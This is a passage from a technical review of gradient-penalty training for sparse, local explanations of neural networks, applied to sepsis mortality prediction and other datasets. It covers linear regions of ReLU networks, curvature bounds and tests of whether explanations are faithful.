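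| Logistic regression with lasso | 0.807 / 23 | 0.498 / 5 | 0.905 / 10 | 0.798 / 38 |
| Plain network | 0.708 / 35 | 0.943 / 8 | 0.905 / 35 | 0.900 / 4,167 |
| Network with weight penalty | 0.816 / 27 | 0.961 / 5 | 0.910 / 15 | 0.862 / 269 |
| Network with gradient penalty | 0.827 / 20 | 0.994 / 2 | 0.910 / 9 | 0.820 / 35 |

### Sepsis deaths

The gradient-penalised network had the highest AUC for sepsis and the shortest lists. An AUC of 0.827 means that, in about 827 of 1,000 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network gives the higher predicted risk to the patient who died. The count is about 816 for the weight-penalised network and 809 for logistic regression. These gains are small, and Ross and colleagues report a single figure for each model, without error bars. Another random start or another split of the patients could change the order.

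The gain over the plain network is much larger, but the plain network is a weak comparison because its AUC of 0.708 is far below that of logistic regression, even though a network of this size can represent a linear function. Ross and colleagues say that it overfitted, learning chance patterns in the training records. The weight penalty alone raised the AUC by 0.108, most of the 0.119 difference between the plain and gradient-penalised networks. Stopping training earlier might also have closed much of this gap, but Ross and colleagues report no such model.

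The lists are also not very short. With 20 of the 47 inputs above the threshold, a doctor would have to read about 20 coefficients for one patient in one four-hour slice, and they could change with the next slice. Logistic regression with the lasso has 23 coefficients, but they are the same for every patient, so the doctor would need to learn them only once.

Halving every gradient would not change the count, so for it to drop from 35 to 20, the penalty must have concentrated the effects on fewer inputs as well as shrinking them. But training penalised nearly the same quantity that the count measures. A low count therefore confirms that the optimisation worked, but cannot show whether the prediction depends on the listed inputs. Ross and colleagues did not run a removal test, which could have shown this.

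The figures also do not show that a gradient penalty always gives shorter lists than a weight penalty at the same accuracy. A stronger weight penalty might also have reduced the count to 20, with an unknown loss of AUC. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against sparsity for many strengths of each penalty.

Sparse gradients do not require small weights. The absolute weights in the sepsis network added up to 740 without a penalty, 32 with the weight penalty and 360 with the gradient penalty. The gradient-penalised network had about eleven times the total absolute weight of the weight-penalised one, yet its lists were shorter.

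### A task with a known answer, and a failure on text

In the synthetic task, the sign of the product of two inputs decides the label within each region, so the right answer is known. Six of the 49 inputs mark the region, and one of these has 10 added to its value. Logistic regression does no better than chance. A high value of one input in the product favours the positive class only if the other is positive, so neither has an overall trend.

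The gradient-penalised network reached an AUC of 0.994 with an average of two effective features, the same as the number of inputs in the product. The count does not show which features these are, but a network could hardly be so accurate without using the right pair. A list of only that pair would still be incomplete, because the network also has to use the region marker to select the pair. Slightly changing the marker would have almost no effect on the output, but moving the example to another region would change which inputs matter.

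The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The gradient penalty cut the effective number of features from 35 to 9 and slightly raised the AUC. But logistic regression with the lasso was almost as accurate with 10, so there was little reason to use a network.

The newsgroup task was to tell posts in a forum on atheism from posts in one on Christianity, based on which of 5,000 words each post contained. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC from 0.900 to 0.820, well below that of ordinary logistic regression. Ross and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not a useful assumption for this dataset. That is plausible, since many words may each carry a little evidence, and the lasso did even worse. The very strong penalty could also have partly caused the drop. The result contradicts the statement in their introduction that the shorter explanations come "at no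 cost to accuracy".

This failure may matter for hospitals, because patient records vary in form. The sepsis data contain a few dozen measurements, most of them informative on their own. Records made up of thousands of diagnosis codes, or of the words in clinical notes, may be more like the newsgroup posts.

### The form of the penalty

The gradient penalty had mixed effects on image data. For handwritten digits, it reduced the effective number of features from 408 to 166, while accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the number only from 1,472 to 1,432, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.3%.

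Ross's 2018 thesis used a larger network and found that the L1 penalty made CIFAR-10 gradients no sparser than a squared penalty did. Ross multiplied the strength of the L1 penalty by 100 to make the two penalties comparable in size. The L1 penalty's one apparent advantage was somewhat better protection against attacks that change every pixel by a small amount.

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the same comparison for sepsis, so it is unclear whether the absolute values in the penalty shortened the patients' lists, as the analogy with the lasso suggests. The plain network had overfitted, and some of its 35 effective features may have reflected noise. A squared gradient penalty might also have removed much of that noise.

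### Laboratory values and their gradients

Ross and colleagues also plotted laboratory values from the sepsis test set against the corresponding gradients of predicted mortality, and marked each test's normal range. Such a plot can reveal errors that don't show up in the AUC. For example, both very low and very high potassium levels are dangerous. A model's coefficient for potassium should therefore be negative when the level is low, since raising it would reduce the risk, and positive when it is high. Logistic regression with potassium as a single input can't do this, because it has only one coefficient for potassium.

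The weight-penalised network was often not much better. Its gradients were similar to the logistic regression coefficients and tended to take a few distinct values. They generally kept the same sign regardless of the laboratory value, even where Ross and colleagues judged this clinically inappropriate. The gradients of the gradient-penalised network often changed smoothly with values outside the normal range, while those of the plain network had less visible structure.

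A second set of plots arranged the patients by the two main directions of variation in all their inputs. The gradient-penalised network's coefficients for the same input again varied across the plot, but more smoothly than the plain network's. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that local explanations can help people understand the network's overall behaviour.

This is evidence that the gradient-penalised network had learned a more sensible function, but it gives little evidence about which explanations were more faithful. If the weight-penalised network's potassium coefficient is positive at every potassium level, that coefficient correctly describes a network that learned a crude relationship between potassium and its prediction.

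The plots also compare different patients. Someone with high lactate usually differs from someone with normal lactate in many other ways, so a smooth trend across patients does not show how the coefficient would change if one patient's lactate rose. No clinicians took part in the study, and Ross and colleagues judged for themselves whether the results made clinical sense, using the normal ranges as a guide.

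### What happened to the predicted risks

Gradient-penalised networks make less certain predictions, and the sepsis plots show that the network was much less certain about survival than about death. Ross and colleagues point out that the penalty becomes large when the probability of either outcome is close to zero. But this applies equally to both outcomes, so something else must explain the difference. Perhaps the network's coefficients were larger for patients who were likely to survive.

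The AUC cannot show this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Ross and colleagues do not report how closely the predicted risks matched actual death rates.

Balancing the classes also changes the risks a model predicts. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients die, but the model is trained on data in which half died. Its log-odds are then too high by log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.1/0.9), or about 2.2. If it predicts a 30% risk for a patient, the log-odds are −0.85. Correcting them lowers them to −3.04, a risk of about 4.5%.

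This correction leaves the log-odds coefficients unchanged but makes the effects on the probability much smaller. A lactate coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to a change in probability of 8.4 percentage points per standard deviation at a risk of 30%, but only 1.7 points at 4.5%. A doctor who relied on the uncorrected figure would overestimate the effect about fivefold.

### The sparse attribution prior

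A larger test with patient data came from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They also penalise explanations during training, but they replace both the gradient and the L1 norm. Instead of the gradient they use expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that draws its baselines from the training data. The score of input i for patient x is

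φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average runs over random training patients x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the patient and the network's average output.

Next, they average the absolute scores over all patients to get one importance φ̄ᵢ for each of the D inputs. They then add a multiple of the following penalty to the prediction error:

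Ω = −(Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ|) / (D · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ) = −2G

G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four inputs, importances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give G = 0, importances of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give 0.5, and importances of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75. Minimising Ω therefore concentrates the importance on a few inputs. Erion and colleagues call this penalty the sparse attribution prior.

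Multiplying all the importances by the same number leaves G unchanged, so shrinking all of a network's effects in proportion lowers an L1 penalty but not one based on G.

Because the prior averages importances over patients, it favours a network that uses the same few inputs for everyone, which is a different aim from that of the 2017 penalty. If there were ten equally large groups of patients, and a different input decided the prediction in each group, every patient's list could have a single entry, which is ideal for a local explanation. But the ten averaged importances could all be equal, and G would then be zero, its worst value.

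Erion and colleagues used data from NHANES I, a US health survey that began in 1971, to predict whether each of 13,000 people was still alive ten years later. The 35 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, became 118 inputs after each category got its own yes-or-no column. They trained on only 100 people, chose the penalty strength from 121 candidates using another 100, and tested on the rest. They repeated this with 200 random samples and compared the methods on the same samples.

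The prior had the highest average AUC and average Gini coefficient of the methods in the main comparison. The next table shows the t statistics for its advantage over other penalties. A t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, so a small but consistent advantage can produce a large t statistic.

| Alternative to the sparse attribution prior | t for AUC | t for Gini coefficient |
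|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Sparse group lasso on all layers | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini penalty on ordinary gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 penalty on ordinary gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

Both changes seem to matter. Replacing the L1 norm with the Gini coefficient narrowed the sparsity gap, even with ordinary gradients. Using expected gradients but keeping the L1 norm narrowed the AUC gap more than the sparsity gap.

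The L1 penalty on ordinary gradients did poorly on both measures, and an L1 penalty on the weights did better. This is the reverse of the order in the sepsis experiment. Erion and colleagues describe their gradient penalty as similar to the one from 2017 but aimed at global sparsity, since they apply it to the average absolute gradient of each input. For an L1 norm, however, this makes no difference. With n patients and g_iℓ as the gradient of input i for patient ℓ,

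Σᵢ (1/n) Σ_ℓ |g_iℓ| = (1/n) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ |g_iℓ|

The left side is the L1 norm of the averages, and the right side is the average of the patients' own L1 norms. The penalties still use different gradients: Ross and colleagues use that of the certainty term H(1/K, ŷ), and Erion and colleagues use that of the model's output. But the experiment tests the 2017 idea more closely than its description suggests, and the idea did badly.

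The results may conflict for several reasons. A network trained on 100 people has far less information than one trained on a large hospital database, and when the penalty strength is chosen using another 100, the choice depends heavily on chance. Many of the survey inputs are also yes-or-no values, so the effect of a very small change in them has little meaning. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on both datasets, so the two studies do not establish which penalty is better for patient data.

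The accuracy advantage of the prior may also be limited to small samples. In *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019), an earlier version of the work, the prior again had the highest AUC when the networks learned from only 100 people. In another comparison, which was not limited to 100 people, all the methods could reach an AUC of 0.85, but the prior's networks were sparser at that level. Sparsity was again measured with the Gini coefficient, which the prior directly optimises and the other methods do not. This favours the prior, just as the effective number of features favoured the method designed around it in the 2017 study.

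Erion and colleagues ran removal tests on synthetic data, but not on the survival networks. In one test, they replaced the inputs that seemed to raise the output most with their average values and measured how far the output changed. Expected gradients scored 3.61, ordinary gradients 0.04 and a random ranking −0.05. Most of the gap between the two gradient methods arises because an ordinary gradient does not include the input's value, and an input with a positive slope lowers the output if its value is below average. Multiplying each gradient by its input raised the score to 3.47 in the earlier version.

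### Later work

The most similar later method, *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023), applies an L1 penalty to the input gradients of each hidden unit instead of those of the network's output. A second term penalises pairs of units whose gradients point in similar directions, so that different units use different inputs. Compared with six common ways of reducing overfitting on 20 public tabular datasets, *TANGOS* had the lowest prediction error on 10 and the second lowest on 6. Its advantage over the best of the six, a squared weight penalty, was statistically significant for both regression (p = 0.006) and classification (p = 0.026).

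These results support using gradient penalties to improve predictions from tables, but they do not concern explanations. A network of such specialised units need not have short lists of relevant inputs. If one unit uses only lactate, another only age and a third only urine output, the network's prediction can still depend on all three. Jeffares and colleagues want the units to cover all the inputs between them, and they leave better interpretability to future work.

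No replication of the sepsis experiment has turned up among computer-science preprints, including those from 2025 and 2026, although a clinical journal may have published one. The idea still appears in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), which suggests designing survival networks that use only a few clinical factors for each patient. Recent tests on hospital records tend to leave the model unchanged, as Fan and colleagues do when they compare ways of explaining it.

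A replication would need few resources. The intensive-care database is freely accessible, and the 2017 network has only about 4,000 parameters, so researchers could train it hundreds of times with different patient splits and penalty strengths. Adding a removal test and comparisons with a squared gradient penalty and a plain network that stops training before it overfits would settle most of the doubts about the original result.

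## How far from the patient does the explanation hold?

A gradient is exact only for a vanishingly small change, but the changes that matter on a ward are large, such as lactate doubling overnight or potassium drifting out of its normal range. For a ReLU network, anyone with access to the weights can calculate how far the inputs can move before the coefficients change. Neither the weight penalty nor the gradient penalty directly controls this distance.

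### Linear regions

As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small example. They set the rows of the inactive units to zero in each matrix of weights, multiply the matrices together, and get one coefficient per input plus an intercept. The coefficients equal the input gradient. All the inputs that switch on the same units form a linear region, and for any x′ in the same region as the patient x,

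f(x′) = f(x) + g · (x′ − x)

with no error. Here f is the log-odds, and the probability still curves. A lactate coefficient of 0.4 takes a 30% risk to 39.0%, while the probability gradient predicts 38.4%.

Within a region, the sums inside the hidden units are linear too, and this locates the region's edges. Let zᵢ(x) be the sum that unit i receives before the ReLU, and ∇zᵢ(x) its gradient with respect to the inputs. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that x′ lies in the patient's region when

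sᵢ · [zᵢ(x) + ∇zᵢ(x) · (x′ − x)] ≥ 0 for every hidden unit i

where sᵢ is 1 if the unit is active for the patient and −1 if it is not. The 2017 sepsis network has 80 hidden units, so 80 inequalities define each of its regions. Each inequality makes a flat cut through the space of inputs, at a distance from the patient of

|zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂

The smallest of these distances is the distance to the nearest edge of the region.

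### An input that is harmless only within a band

In the two-unit network z = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂), the effects of x₂ cancel at (1, 0.5), so the list contains only x₁, with a coefficient of 2. Both units stay active while x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁. At (1, 0.5), the units' sums are 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each sum by the length of its gradient, √2, gives distances of 1.06 and 0.35 to the two boundaries. A patient reaches the nearest boundary point, (0.75, 0.75), if x₁ falls by 0.25 and x₂ rises by 0.25. If only x₂ rises, the patient reaches the boundary at x₂ = 1.

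Beyond that point the second unit is off and x₂ has a coefficient of 1. At x₂ = 2 the output is 3, but the explanation's zero coefficient for x₂ implies an output of 2. The same happens at x₂ = −2. With x₁ fixed at 1, the output is 2 when x₂ is between −1 and 1, and 1 + |x₂| outside that range.

A laboratory value such as potassium could behave like this, since it is harmless near the middle of its range and dangerous when too high or too low. Suppose the log-odds of death are z − 3. The patient's risk then stays at 27% until x₂ reaches 1, but rises to 50% at x₂ = 2. A doctor who took the zero to mean that potassium does not matter to the model would misjudge how the predicted risk responds to the kind of change that potassium monitoring is meant to catch.

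Running the network again with lactate raised by one standard deviation can detect this. If the same units are active as before, the log-odds coefficient is exact for the whole step, because linear regions are convex and so contain the straight line between any two of their points. Lee and colleagues extend the check to combinations of changes. If changing each single input by ε in either direction stays inside the region, the network is linear for every set of changes whose absolute sizes add up to ε or less. With 47 inputs, this takes 94 runs.

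The explanation is guaranteed to hold up to the nearest boundary, but it may remain a fair approximation well beyond it. In a network with one hidden layer, switching unit i changes the coefficient of input j by |aᵢwᵢⱼ|, which may be tiny, and the resulting error grows gradually from zero at the boundary. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the linear regions of their networks while keeping much of the accuracy, which suggests that many regions have similar coefficients.

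### Regions near real data

Even small networks have many regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region in networks trained on artificial data. There were 2,517 regions with four inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units, and about 624,000 with four such layers. For a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, trained on Californian housing data, they stopped the search at 8 million. They also prove that, in a network of any size with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d, so a typical house in the training data was in a region with over 16 neighbours, each normally with its own coefficients.

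The number of neighbours does not measure how close they are. Özkan and Hirsch (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*. They used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 breast masses, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to recognise malignant masses. They then drew straight lines between pairs of held-out cases and located every point on each line where a unit switched on or off.

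Before training, a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46 switches, and a line between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71. Training reduced the count between malignant cases by 24%, to roughly 35, and raised the count between malignant and benign cases by 19%, to roughly 84. The count for lines between random points unrelated to the data fell by only 4%. In all 50 combinations of data split and random start, the count fell between malignant cases and rose between malignant and benign cases.

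Training had thus moved boundaries out of each class and into the space between classes, which helps explanations of typical cases. Borderline cases, for which a doctor may most want an explanation, probably have more boundaries around them.

The regions are small even within a class. With 30 standardised inputs, two cases picked at random are typically about √60, or 7.7, standard deviations apart. Between such a pair, 35 switches would be about 0.2 standard deviations apart on average, so a step of one standard deviation along the line would cross four or five of them. Almost every switch also changed the slope of the output, but Özkan and Hirsch did not measure how much the coefficients changed. They used one dataset and did not train with a gradient penalty.

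### Curvature in smooth networks

A network with smooth units such as softplus has no boundaries, and its coefficients change continuously. Its second derivatives give the speed of that change. To second order,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g · d + ½ dᵀH d

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at x. If the curvature stays between −M and M in every direction along the way from x to x + d, the error of the linear explanation satisfies

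|f(x + d) − f(x) − g · d| ≤ ½ M ‖d‖₂²

Suppose lactate has a coefficient of 0.4 and M is 0.6. For a rise of one standard deviation, the error is at most 0.3, so the true effect on the log-odds is between 0.1 and 0.7. A predicted probability of 30% would therefore rise to between 32% and 46%. For a rise of half a standard deviation, the predicted effect on the log-odds is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.075, a quarter of the limit for a full standard deviation.

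*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) measures curvature relative to the length of the gradient, on the grounds that a model's non-linearity should not depend on how steep the model is. Under this measure, a steep linear function has zero curvature, and a network cannot lower its curvature by shrinking all its effects by the same factor.

A user can learn about other inputs from a gradient only if some limit of this kind holds. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who already knows the model's prediction for one case. They call an explanation informative if it also narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other cases. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient is never informative, because a differentiable function's value and slope at one point don't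 restrict its values elsewhere. A gradient becomes informative when the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are low. Without such knowledge, even seeing the list for every training patient wouldn't help, because the negative result covers any finite number of explanations.

### Short lists with a short reach

A sparse gradient does not show how far the explanation holds. Changing the two-unit network's weights on x₂ to 1.9 and −1.9 leaves the explanation and the gradient penalty at (1, 0.5) unchanged. But it reduces the second unit's sum to 0.05 and moves the nearest boundary from 0.35 away to 0.023 away. Raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.53 then crosses that boundary, and at x₂ = 2 the output is 4.8. An explanation can also be long and hold everywhere, as it does for a logistic regression with 40 large coefficients.

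The smooth function ½kx² has a slope of zero at x = 0 whatever its curvature k, so a patient at the bottom of a U-shaped risk curve gets a coefficient of zero whether the sides of the U are shallow or steep.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for whole datasets. They measure how densely boundaries are packed around the data when small random noise shifts the biases. This density depends on the gradients of the hidden units and on how close each unit is to switching, the same two quantities as in the distance formula. Up to correction terms and a factor for the steepness of the later layers, the density bounds the average length of the output's gradient from above. A small average gradient does not imply a low density, because hidden units with large gradients can cancel in the output. In their experiments,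 the density typically fell as squared weight decay became stronger.

Very strong gradient penalties may encourage misleading short lists. Suppose one group of patients lies near x = 0 with log-odds of −2, and another near x = 10 with log-odds of 2. A straight line through both has a slope of 0.4 at every patient. A function that is flat around each group and rises steeply in the gap has no slope at any patient, so its penalty is zero. Every patient's list would then be empty, and correct close to that patient, even though the two groups have risks of 12% and 88%.

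The flattening near the edges of the data in Ross's two-input problem is similar. In a hospital, patients near the edges have extreme measurements and are often the sickest, and their explanations might list almost no inputs.

A penalty on second derivatives worked better in Ross's problem, even when it was much larger than the prediction error, and gave wider, flatter transitions between the classes. This is probably because the penalty is zero wherever the slope is constant, so the network can't reduce it further by making its output flat. However, the evidence is a single plot of a toy problem, and the penalty does not shorten the lists.

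It is also expensive, since computing the second derivatives multiplies the cost of training by the number of inputs. Ross describes a cheaper estimate, which compares the gradient at each example with the gradient at slightly noisy copies:

(1/σ²) · average of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + ε)‖₂², with noise ε of standard deviation σ

For a ReLU network, comparing the coefficients with those at a noisy copy can also reveal changes that a penalty on the exact second derivatives of the log-odds could not address. Those derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the penalty would have no effect. A noisy copy can fall in a different linear region of the network, where the coefficients may change.

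### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues train networks to have larger linear regions. The obvious method is to reward the distance from each training example to its nearest boundary, but this distance is the smallest of many ratios, which makes the loss hard to optimise. They therefore split the ratio into two parts and add to the prediction error, averaged over the hidden units,

λ · ( ‖∇zᵢ‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|) )

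The first part makes each unit's sum change slowly as the inputs change. The second pushes the sum at least 1 away from zero, where the unit would switch. Neither part includes the output's gradient, so the output can still be steep and depend on every input.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a fully connected network with four layers.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to nearest boundary | Distinct linear regions among 10,000 test images |
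|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Region-enlarging, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Region-enlarging, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew about 15-fold at the same accuracy and about 50-fold when accuracy was one percentage point lower. When Lee and colleagues measured distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the increases were 10-fold and 30-fold. After ordinary training, no two test images shared a region. With C = 1, some images shared a region and therefore had identical coefficients, including similar-looking images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7.

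These gains are large in relative terms, but the starting values were very small. Even 0.03 would be far too short for a clinical explanation if the unit were a standard deviation. A network for hospital records has fewer inputs and hidden units, so its regions may be larger, but Lee and colleagues did not test one. On photographs, with a much larger network, the benefit was small. The median of the largest gradient change they found near each image fell by 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047.

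The time the region-enlarging step takes depends on how one computes the gradients of the hidden units. On the digits, it took 312 milliseconds with standard backpropagation for each unit, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for an ordinary training step. Lee and colleagues reduced the 312 milliseconds to 27 by using the fact that the network is linear when the active units are fixed. They run a linear copy of the network on an all-zero input and on inputs with a single 1, and the differences give the gradients of every unit at once. Sampling three of the 784 pixels at each step reduced the time to 3 milliseconds, with comparable accuracy and distances.

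### Controlling the gradient between training examples

A gradient penalty constrains a network's gradients only at the training examples. Varga and colleagues found no sign that ordinary training produces networks that violate the constraint between examples, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) did, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They used the version of the penalty in which an expert marks irrelevant inputs, and marked the second input as irrelevant in a problem with two inputs. The boundary between the classes was almost exactly vertical at each training point, as intended, but it curved between the points, so predictions still depended on the second input. A strong penalty on the squared weights straightened the boundary.

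A theorem about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with an adjustable smoothness, supports this. Even if the slope for the second input is exactly zero at every training point, changing that input can still move the prediction by at least an amount that grows with the size of the change and with how wiggly the functions are. The remedy is to make the functions smoother overall, but this also weakens the response to the inputs that should matter. The theorem does not cover neural networks, though the small experiment used one.

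Heo and colleagues propose controlling the prediction over a range instead. Their loss adds the worst prediction error that can arise when the marked inputs move by up to κ. One way to limit that error is interval bound propagation, which passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer. In the two-unit network with x₁ = 1 and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 1, the first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the output between 1 and 3. The true output is always 2. The bounds are valid but loose because the calculation ignores that one unit falls as the other rises.

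Robust training also becomes less effective when many inputs are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which D irrelevant inputs happen to equal the outcome, while one relevant input equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1/K. Averaging over random changes to the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant inputs and 0.1 for 90. They got their best results by combining robust training with the gradient penalty.

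Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the gradient penalty to the worst point near each example instead of the example itself:

max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂

Here m is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If this maximum is δ, moving the marked inputs by a distance r ≤ ε changes the output by at most δr. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, δε(1 + ε/2), from a second-order expansion. They assume that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is not true in general. The limit δr holds without this assumption.

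The largest change from the gradient at the example is intractable to compute exactly, but random sampling, gradient-based search or interval bounds can approximate it. Sampling and search can miss the point where the change is largest, while interval bounds overestimate the change. This measure suits local explanations better than the largest gradient does, since a large gradient that stays constant still gives a good explanation.

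The main measure is accuracy in the worst group of test cases, where relying on a marked input does the most harm. On digits with an added misleading cue, this accuracy was 22% after ordinary training, 85% with the pointwise gradient penalty, 88% with Heo and colleagues' combined method and 95% with the interval version of the new penalty. On photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 52%, 63%, 71% and 72%, in the same order, and the sampling version of the new penalty reached 78%.

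These results favour controlling a neighbourhood over controlling a point, but they do not come from sparse explanations. Someone had already marked which inputs to ignore, whereas a sparse list should be found without such marks and should differ between patients. A trainer could penalise all inputs and use an L1 norm instead of the Euclidean norm, but Ghitu and colleagues did not test this. Their data were also images and film reviews, not hospital records.

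### Reporting the range with the list

Günther and colleagues suggest a remedy that leaves the network alone: accompany the explanation with information about how stable it is. For a ReLU network this could be a range for each coefficient. Input j can rise by t before unit i switches, where

t = −zᵢ(x) / (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ)

for the units where this is positive, and the smallest such t ends the range. Negative values give the limit for a fall in the same way. At (1, 0.5), the entry for x₂ would read "0, valid from −1 to 1". With 47 inputs, Lee and colleagues' linear copy supplies all the gradients in 48 runs.

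Each range assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. For example, when x₁ falls to 0.75, the upper limit for x₂ falls from 1 to 0.75. The ranges could also be too narrow to be useful, as the distances for digits were. In that case, a forward difference over a clinically realistic step is more helpful because it is exact no matter how many boundaries the step crosses.

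## Do gradient penalties make explanations show what the model depends on?

A doctor who reads a coefficient as a measure of how much the prediction depends on that input can be misled, even if the coefficient is exact over a known range. That reading assumes that inputs with larger gradients matter more. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on image classifiers and found that it failed for many ordinary networks but held much better for adversarially trained ones, which also tend to have sparser gradients. This result is the best reason to hope that a gradient penalty makes an explanation more faithful as well as shorter, but newer studies suggest that any such gain may be small.

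### A test that retrains the network

A network's predictions may change simply because blanked-out examples look odd, so Shah and colleagues train new networks on the altered examples:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
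3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients contain more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average.

Ordinary networks with two hidden layers passed the test on photographs of house numbers, but on small pictures of clothes they did no better than a random ranking. For ResNets, a common type of deep image network, the difference was negative on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class set of larger photographs whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

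Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four datasets, and the differences generally grew with larger alteration budgets. Three other types of image network showed a similar contrast. With 20% of the pixels kept, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 points after adversarial training. The findings also held for gradients of the training loss, which are closer to the quantity that Ross and colleagues penalise.

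### Images with an irrelevant half

In real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

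Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the predictions depended on the digit. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, but those of the ordinary networks also highlighted the pattern.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage. The digit can appear in either block, so an ordinary network responds to digit-like strokes in both, and its gradient for one image also highlights the block where the digit appears in other images. When they tested this by putting the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Five other explanation methods, including integrated gradients, showed the same leakage in ordinary networks.

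A leaked gradient still correctly gives the output's rate of change, because drawing part of a digit over the pattern would change the output. It misleads only if it is read as explaining what produced the current prediction. Similarly, if potassium decides the prediction for some patients, it could be listed in the explanation for a patient whose high risk comes entirely from lactate.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) points out that a linear model has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient cannot show which parts of a particular image mattered.

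### A proof, and what a penalty would do

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simple network. In their theorem, each example consists of several blocks of inputs. One block in the first half contains a signal whose sign gives the class, and all blocks contain weak noise. The network has one hidden ReLU layer of unlimited width. If training converges, it reaches a classifier that maximizes the smallest margin of any example. They prove that one such classifier has equally large gradients in every block of the first half and zero gradients in the second. It ignores the blocks that never contain the signal, but its gradient does not show which block contains the signal in a given example. The theorem establishes only that this classifier exists, so others with the same margin might have better gradients.

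One experiment used a version with ten inputs and no noise. One of the first five inputs was 1 or −1, all the others were 0, and the sign gave the class. In ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units, the first five inputs had equal gradients. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.35 per input, the gradients clearly highlighted the one nonzero input.

The same problem shows what a gradient penalty might do. Adding up the five inputs solves the task, but every gradient then has five entries of 1. Another solution ignores each input until it is more than t away from zero, by replacing x with

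s(x) = sign(x) · max(0, |x| − t) / (1 − t)

and adding up the results. On every example it gives the same output as the plain sum, but its gradient has a single entry, 1/(1 − t).

| | Plain sum | Threshold t = 0.1 | Threshold t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with non-zero gradients | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 5 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Change in output if another of the five inputs rises from 0 to 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |
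| Change in output if it rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a positive example after the worst alteration of 0.35 per input | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

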